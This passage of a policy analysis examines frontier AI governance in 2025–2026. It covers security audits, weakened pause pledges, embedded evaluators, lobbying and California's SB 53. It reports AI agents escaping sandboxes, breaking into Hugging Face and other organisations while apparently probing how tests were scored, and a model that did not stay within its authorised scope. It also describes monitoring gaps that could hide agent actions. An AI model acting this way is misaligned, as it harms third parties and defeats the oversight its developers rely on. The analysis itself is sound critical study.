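
Outsiders already check security in several other industries. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven US systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that created these systems believed market forces alone would not provide adequate protection. The systems check compliance through methods such as audits and required reports, and can penalise organisations that fall short. Security gaps were more common where checks or enforcement were weak.

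Mitch and colleagues outline how similar systems could work for AI. In an industry-run version, a developer would assess itself, undergo an outside audit, and appear in a public register if it passed. In a government-run version, high-risk developers would submit security plans and face inspections and government penetration tests. Both versions allow publishing the names of companies that don't comply. The auditor or inspector would see a company's defences, while the public would mainly learn whether the company had passed.

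Publishing only an audit's result could still help attackers choose a target if the company failed. The regulator could give the company time to fix the problem before publishing, as security researchers do when they report a flaw. A pass is much less useful to attackers, because knowing that a company has reached SL3 doesn't help them get in, and RAND has already published the general measures. So the risk of helping attackers is a weak argument against confidential audits with published results.

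The burden on developers is a better argument against government-enforced standards, which Mitch and colleagues expect to bring the most security but also the highest costs. A voluntary certificate would cost less, but its organisers might have to relax the requirements to persuade companies to join. It would probably do little to improve security at a company that was content with SL2.

### Universities and open research

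Universities rarely have a frontier model to guard. They also publish the weights of many models they make. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once anyone can download it.

Companies, as well as universities, defend open weights. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies argued that open models help people find and fix vulnerabilities. Hugging Face, for example, used open models to help investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents after safeguards on closed models blocked some of its work.

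A university that decides a model is too dangerous to publish, as it might with some biological models, has to protect the weights in a setting designed for sharing. Students and visiting researchers come and go, several departments may use the same computers, and people often work on their own laptops. Even SL2 would require the team to keep the weights off those laptops and track every copy on the network. SL3 adds dedicated devices and a programme to detect insider threats, which few professors could run on a research grant. This is another reason for a national institute to host the riskiest models.

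A company can protect a model's weights and still publish a paper on how the model works, although a detailed paper may help competitors build their own. Security conflicts much more with open research when the method itself must be kept secret. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five-level approach to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress, and identifies 44 ways that such knowledge could leak. Someone can reveal an important technique in a short conversation or by leaving it visible on a screen.

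RAND describes what protecting a particular insight would probably take, but doesn't recommend that researchers protect every insight. A university could have to restrict seminars, conference talks and work with colleagues elsewhere, which are how academics normally share and check results. Those restrictions might be justified for a technique that made a dangerous capability much easier to build, but for ordinary AI research they would prevent much of the outside scrutiny that universities are well placed to provide.

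## Conduct under pressure: incidents, pauses and withdrawn pledges

Protecting model weights also protects a company's business, so good weight security is weak evidence of what the company would do if safety and profit conflicted. Pausing training or holding back a finished model, by contrast, costs money straight away. By July 2026, Anthropic and three other leading companies had weakened or dropped their promises to pause. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks) had broken into other organisations' systems, and both companies stopped some of their work in response.

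### Anthropic's pause pledge before and after February 2026

Under the original version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would put a specified safeguard in place or pause if a model reached a certain level of capability (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the core commitment to pause development if the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

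Suppose a model crosses a threshold and the matching safeguard won't be ready for three months. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to wait, whatever its rivals were doing. Under the new one, it could carry on unless it was well ahead of them. Companies at the frontier usually have close rivals, so the new policy may rarely lead to a pause.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The worry is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one will take the lead and build the most capable models with weaker safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown, which created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems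 lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

Karnofsky's reason is more persuasive, because people who test a model shouldn't have to worry about the consequences of an honest result. But Anthropic could have dealt with this by letting an outside body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Kaplan's argument is harder to accept as a reason for changing the policy, since Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge. The new version is least likely to apply when companies are racing each other, which is when the public would most need a pause pledge.

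Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns, even at a company that started out caring about safety.

### Weaker pledges at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

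The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger thresholds. Some companies justified this with conditions about competitors. The institute's reviewers called the change a "moving goalpost". The institute recommended that Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, reverse it. The reviewers' description doesn't depend on their views about catastrophe, and anyone can check it by comparing the old and new policies. Still, several of the reviewers are known for their concerns about advanced AI, as Axios pointed out, so they were unlikely to welcome a weaker pledge.

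In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the institute, however, these statements were heavily conditional. A pause would require several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time, under identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first, and the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

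A joint pause would keep less careful rivals from gaining a lead, since they would have stopped too. But a company can support one without ever expecting to carry it out. The pledge that all four companies signed in Seoul in 2024 did not require rivals to stop as well. If the companies thought then that stopping alone would be dangerous, they should have said so when they signed.

### Cheaper rules that companies avoided

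The argument about rivals is much weaker when a rule would only delay a company by a few days or require it to publish a report. Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, tracks changes to companies' safety policies and possible violations of them, and has documented several such cases.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having high cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. If a company can't measure the ability that triggers a safeguard, it can keep concluding that the safeguard doesn't apply yet.

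The same month, Google released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had done further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is plausible but unconfirmed, and Google may well have done the tests it described without publishing them.

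xAI's case is more clear-cut. In August 2025 the company published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

### Agents in other organisations' systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that the models had none of the usual safeguards because OpenAI was relying on the sandbox to contain them. The models escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

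METR investigated the incident and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

Monitoring failed as well as the sandbox. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every test and training run in which models used tools. It later said, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. If so, it had stronger safeguards on its customers' use of its models than on its own research.

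On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's case the models escaped from their sandbox, whereas Anthropic had accidentally given its models internet access.

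That distinction matters for repairs, because OpenAI needed stronger containment and Anthropic needed to check that its test environment was sealed off, but it matters little to the organisations affected. Both companies had tested models with strong hacking abilities without making sure that the models couldn't reach real targets.

Axios wrote in August that every major AI lab had recently reported cyber incidents. That would include Google and Meta, but the statement doesn't give the dates, causes or victims needed to compare them with OpenAI and Anthropic.

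The well-known incidents also seem to be a small part of the total. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, says OpenAI has reviewed its models' activity since July and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In November California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident just one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The figure of 80 is an allegation in a lawsuit, and it doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's figure because it counts incidents rather than organisations.

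### How quickly did the companies disclose?

| Incident | When it happened | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible |
| Anthropic's agents and three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July |
| OpenAI's model and an outside chatbot | 20 September 2026 | OpenAI disclosed it by 25 September |

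The July dates for OpenAI come from its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents fairly quickly, within about a week. By then the victim had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could not have kept the whole incident secret.

Anthropic announced its breaches itself, which counts in its favour, but it did so more than three months after the tests began and two weeks after Hugging Face had drawn attention to the problem. That delay is bad if Anthropic knew about the breaches in April, but much more excusable if it found them in July by reviewing old tests. How quickly a company discloses a breach after discovering it is a fairer measure of its honesty than the total delay, which also reflects the quality of its monitoring.

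OpenAI handled another case worse. Its models had gained unintended access to Australian government websites during internal training and testing. The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and admitted that the company had responded badly. Companies seldom volunteer such admissions. This one suggests that OpenAI knew others expected a proper response, which is one sign of a norm, even though the company had not followed it in this case.

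OpenAI disclosed the September incident much faster, within five days. By then it had been through two months of investigations and had far more reason to expect that someone would find out.

### OpenAI's training pauses

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restored this work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this type of training, developers reward a model for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

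OpenAI was also developing Astra, a model not involved in the incident. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, and a White House official said the company had told the administration voluntarily.

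In February, by contrast, OpenAI read the same framework narrowly enough to release GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards. Astra was more dangerous, and OpenAI had since seen what its models could do outside a sandbox. The company may have become more careful, or the rule may just have become harder to avoid through a narrow reading.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the critical level and said it now had sufficient safeguards for release. It had restarted its largest training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. At first, only a group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

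OpenAI paused again after 20 September, when a model in training reached a chatbot outside the company. The Straits Times attributes the escape to a configuration error, while The Geek reports that OpenAI could not establish the exact route. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it restarted on 1 October. The public learned of this three weeks later, when OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October.

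The September pause led OpenAI to test and repair its research environment. It set teams of agents to attack the environment, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited internet connection. OpenAI fixed these and now trains its frontier models on a stored copy of the web, with no live internet access. It plans to keep this restriction until it considers its safeguards adequate. The restriction is a bigger sacrifice than a short delay, because a model trained on stored pages may get less practice with the sites it will have to use later.

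OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The Wall Street Journal had reported in September that OpenAI was shelving the model's planned October release. According to Reuters' summary of that report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

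| Measure | How long it lasted | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest training run | Until 28 August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's hold on GPT-6.1 Astra | Release planned for October, still held back on 18 November | The Wall Street Journal, then OpenAI |
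| Anthropic's halt to external cyber evaluations and pause in higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Anthropic |

OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't say how large they were. Its most specific figure is for monitoring, which it estimated would add roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also committed to a rule that staff who receive an alert about a critical security boundary are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

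Outsiders have confirmed little of this. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

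OpenAI has also proposed a more lasting rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and lists only initial guidelines. By November, though, it was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release.

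### Anthropic's narrower halt

On 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later OpenAI announced a pause. Axios called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

However, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These measures covered the kind of work that had gone wrong, while the rest of its development continued.

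Anthropic's narrower halt doesn't necessarily mean it was less careful than OpenAI. Anthropic blamed a setup error, which a company can fix without stopping everything, while OpenAI had found that an unreleased model might be at the critical level. But Anthropic relied on its own report about its own safeguards when it judged that it did not need a wider pause. Under the older policy, it would at least have had to explain how those safeguards met a standard it had set before the incident.

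Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that what matters is whether companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, and that OpenAI's pause was a good sign. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment from inside the company. The market pressure was considerable because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public.

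### The promise to let evaluators in

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same. The case for embedding evaluators is that much of the danger arises before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

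Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet because of its existing commercial ties with Anthropic.

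METR is a stronger choice. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR began receiving employee-like access in October and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. So far the evidence that METR has this access comes from Anthropic, and METR's published reports should clarify its extent.

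OpenAI's programme got off to a worse start. In October the company fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Both accounts could be true if the employees shared something with the evaluators without authorisation. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed the two men's account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

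It announced four of them on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
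| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out each organization's terms. Transluce, for example, will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation.

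This is more access than most outside testers get, but less than an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so someone worried about a manager's decision is unlikely to come forward.

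OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up and he considers the assessors credible, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's earlier, stronger promise. He notes that OpenAI did not mention that promise and instead presented the programme as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement signed in late September. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

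Apollo's publication terms are better than its access terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then at least know that something was missing, which they often can't tell from an ordinary system card.

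### A changed norm, damage control or expected regulation?

The timing of most of these responses is consistent with damage control. OpenAI paused after a public breach, Anthropic halted its evaluations after disclosing its own breaches, and the promises about evaluators came while both companies were under heavy criticism. With share sales approaching, another incident like the one involving Hugging Face could have been expensive, so a company could have had reason to pause for two weeks on financial grounds alone.

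That explanation fits GPT-6.1 Astra less well. OpenAI held the model back because of its own tests, not because the model had harmed anyone, and the public first heard about it from a newspaper. A company looking for good publicity would probably have announced the decision itself. OpenAI may still have been trying to avoid a scandal, but delaying unsafe models for that reason is close to what advocates of safety norms want.

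Expected regulation seems to have had less effect on the pauses. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is trivial next to the cost of delaying a flagship model. President Trump had praised AI executives for their "self-policing". The companies had more reason to fear investigations and lawsuits. Tom's Guide reports that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into AI companies. California's suit came later, too late to explain the summer's pauses or even the November programme, for which OpenAI had been finalising contracts in October.

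Anthropic's response to SB 53, the clearest response to a law, made its binding commitments weaker. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document to comply, and left its detailed commitments in its voluntary policy. According to Gallagher, the legal document defines levels of risk but does not attach binding safeguards to them. Anthropic could therefore drop its pause pledge two months later without breaking a commitment that the law enforced.

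There is also some evidence of a norm, mostly in how people reacted. Freedman argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. Employees who resign over unsafe work hurt the company because they are hard to replace. Altman's decision to match Amodei's promise is also evidence of a norm, since it suggests he thought refusing would look bad. The firing of the three safety researchers is evidence against a strong norm, at least if their account is right.

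Leading companies now seem to expect one another to stop and explain themselves after a serious incident. There is much less evidence that they expect one another to stop before an incident happens. GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a company doing that, and the weakened pause pledges suggest that companies don't want to be obliged to do so again.

A few cases like these can disprove the claim that no leading company will ever delay a model for safety, but they can't show how often companies delay models, because the companies choose most of what becomes public. If a company found a reason to pause ten times and paused twice, outsiders might hear only about the two. All the cases come from a few months when OpenAI and Anthropic were under unusual scrutiny, which makes them a poor guide to what either company would do under less scrutiny and with a rival about to overtake it.

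The embedded evaluators could provide better evidence. METR's work at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, possibly the one on hold until 28 August. METR has access to monitoring records and earlier versions of the model. With records of when the run stopped and restarted, it could check a pause that the public knows about only from OpenAI.

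## Policy engagement: positions on laws, open letters and surveys

AI companies often say that they can't pause alone because less careful rivals would carry on. A law would bind the rivals too, so a company that means this has a reason to support one. Companies' responses to bills are therefore a useful test of what they say about safety, though a company can also oppose a bill because it is badly written.

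### Expertise, opinions and money

"Policy engagement" can mean giving expertise, stating a view, or spending money to influence a law, and each leaves a different record.

Organizations that contribute expertise to policy are usually named in a list of contributors. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, helped draft Chinese national standards, according to the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Such a list shows who took part but not whether they tried to make the standard stricter or weaker.

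Letters, testimony and blog posts make a company's position easier to interpret. But a company can also let a trade association oppose a bill for it, and outsiders then can't tell how strongly the company agrees.

In the United States, political groups report what they raise and spend, and lobbyists report their clients and fees. Lobbying reports generally name the bills discussed but not whether the client supported or opposed them, so they are most useful when read alongside the company's letters.

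The largest sums in the index are for elections. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz set up Leading the Future, which has raised more than $125 million since mid-2025 to fight "burdensome regulation", including requirements for safety testing before release. By May 2026 it had spent almost $16 million on candidates from both parties who support a national framework for AI. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports AI guardrails and plans to back 30 to 50 candidates.

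OpenAI's head of global affairs says the company does not directly fund any super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Brockman's involvement is therefore evidence about one of OpenAI's leaders, but it does not prove company policy. Still, he is OpenAI's president, so it would be naive to treat his politics as unrelated to the company's.

### Where companies stood on particular laws

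California's SB 1047 would have required safety measures, including third-party evaluations and incident reporting, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The state's SB 53, which followed in 2025, focuses on transparency. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027, while Illinois's SB 315 also requires safety audits. The table shows the positions the Future of Life Institute recorded by June 2026, including those of trade groups.

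| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | EU AI Act | Federal law overriding state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Supported | None recorded | Supported | None recorded | Opposed in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public position | None recorded | Supported | Sought weaker rules | Supported |
| Google DeepMind | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade groups opposed | Trade group opposed | Sought weaker rules | Called for federal leadership |
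| Meta | Opposed | No public position | Opposed through affiliated groups | Trade group opposed | Sought weaker rules | Supported |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported | No public position | No public position | No public position | No public position | No public position |

The index does not record positions on California's SB 813, a proposal to let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers' precautions. It covers the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI under a separate indicator, because companies choose whether to sign it. Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025.

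Anthropic has the strongest record of support, though it helped reshape SB 1047 before its chief executive concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic may have wanted a better law or a weaker one, and finding out which would require comparing the changes it requested with the final text.

The evidence about Google is less direct. Its position on all three later state bills is inferred from the positions of its trade groups, and a company may belong to a trade group for reasons unrelated to AI. Still, Google could have publicly disagreed with the groups, and the index records no case in which it did.

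### Do public messages match positions on laws?

The Future of Life Institute claims that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on laws. Its evidence is much stronger for some of these companies than for others.

OpenAI fits the claim best, at least until 2025. In 2023 Sam Altman urged US senators to require licences and outside audits. The same year, OpenAI lobbied EU officials to spare models such as GPT-4 from strict obligations unless someone adapted them for particular uses. It then opposed SB 1047, partly because of the bill's third-party evaluations. In 2025 Altman told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". His public statements then contradicted OpenAI's lobbying less, but only because he had stopped asking for strict rules.

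OpenAI broke with this pattern in 2026 when it endorsed SB 315, an Illinois bill that includes audits, after objecting to outside evaluations in California. It may have changed its mind, or it may have decided that a common standard among states was the best it could get. Either way, supporting a law that will burden the company is better evidence of its safety norms than a speech about safety.

At Google, the divergence is partly between leaders. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has compared the urgency of AI's risks to that of climate change, and his co-founder Shane Legg has said that AI can and should be regulated. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at the 2025 summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out. Google's lobbying is broadly consistent with Pichai's remark.

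The claim about laws is weakest for xAI. Musk supported SB 1047, but the index found no public position from his company on anything else in the table, which doesn't mean xAI opposes those measures. xAI's conduct conflicts with Musk's warnings, for example when it released a model that failed the company's own honesty rule, but that isn't evidence about its position on laws.

Meta is more consistent than OpenAI, since its leaders historically played down extreme risks and the company opposed laws meant to reduce them. But consistency is a poor measure of safety. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for AI regulation, so it makes sense to read a company's objections to a bill before counting its opposition as a failing.

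### Reasons for wanting one national rule

The most common objection to state laws is that companies would have to follow a different set of rules in each state. OpenAI told California's governor that such a patchwork could slow innovation without making AI safer. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents do differ:

| Rule | Main deadline | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
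| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after the company determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

A company could meet all of these by working to the shortest applicable deadline and filling in several forms, which is a nuisance but hardly a threat to innovation. Conflicting rules about the models themselves would be a much bigger problem, because a developer can't easily train a separate frontier model for each state.

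The argument for overriding state AI laws would also be stronger if there were a national rule to replace them. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override these laws but proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks, independent checks or minimum standards. A company that supports overriding state laws on those terms is supporting fewer rules, even if it would prefer a good federal law.

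Some supporters of federal AI regulation also support state regulation. Anthropic said it preferred federal action on frontier safety but endorsed California's SB 53 because AI was developing too quickly to wait. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate large AI developers, while opposing federal attempts to block state regulation, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

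Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the bill includes internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent evaluation. Companies' positions on the bill should show which of them wanted a national rule and which just disliked state rules.

Companies have raised other objections. Google argued that Europe should regulate particular uses of AI instead of classing general-purpose models as high-risk. TechNet, a group that represents Google, warned that the disclosures in SB 53 could reveal trade secrets or worsen security weaknesses. Meta wanted exemptions for open-source systems in the EU.

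Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, believes that some large companies use exaggerated fears to lobby for rules that would lock out smaller competitors. This is a serious concern about regulation in general but a weak argument against SB 53. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the law applies only to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Its heaviest duties fall on those that also earn more than $500 million a year in revenue.

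### Did the laws change what companies do?

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and send California summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and give staff a way to raise concerns.

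Some changes in companies' frameworks look like responses to the law. Meta says in its updated framework that it will give authorities summaries of the risks from internal use, as appropriate. This is so close to a duty in SB 53 that the law probably prompted it. Anthropic's compliance document is less detailed than its voluntary policy, but it does name the role that takes charge of an incident and describe how the company will report to authorities by the legal deadlines.

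Other changes are harder to attribute. Google says it aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety, but the previous version of its framework already included this. Google DeepMind has also extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use. xAI replaced a draft that was mostly placeholders with a fuller framework in August 2025, several months before SB 53 took effect. xAI was late in meeting its Seoul commitment and may also have been preparing for new laws.

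According to the index, which cites OpenAI's questionnaire answer, the company has no policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents, even though SB 53 requires it to report some of them. The answer may refer only to OpenAI's voluntary rules, but the company would probably have mentioned the law if it had built it into its routine procedures.

The comparison suggests that the laws have affected companies' documentation more than the limits they set themselves. As legal deadlines approached, five leading companies published new or updated frameworks that were fuller than before. Four of the five had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. SB 53 did not prevent this because it lets companies write their own rules.

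SB 53 also requires companies to follow the rules they publish, so the disputes over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's Deep Think matter more than they would have before 2026. Both companies deny breaking their rules, but if the Midas Project is right that either did, that company may also have broken the law. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a release.

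California's attorney general can sue companies that violate the reporting and framework rules, but the maximum penalty is $1 million. Anthropic earned about that much every half hour in early 2026, based on the annualised revenue of nearly $20 billion that Gallagher cites. A public finding that a company had broken the law might hurt it more than the fine.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues that SB 53 is right not to prescribe technical standards, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to keep up. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the standards but doesn't want AI companies to write them either. American accounting standards come from an expert non-profit body under a federal regulator. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI. The government would set the goals, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop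 ways of meeting them. Those bodies would need enough independence to turn away a company that paid them, or the competition could favour the most lenient bodies.

### California's lawsuit and its use of older laws

The Hugging Face attack exposed another limit of SB 53. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, but it is debatable whether that counts as a critical safety incident under the law.

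California sued OpenAI on 16 November under general laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

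No court has yet tested these allegations. The state also says that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. That is a reasonable complaint about fairness but a weak defence, since a company can be at fault even if its competitors are too.

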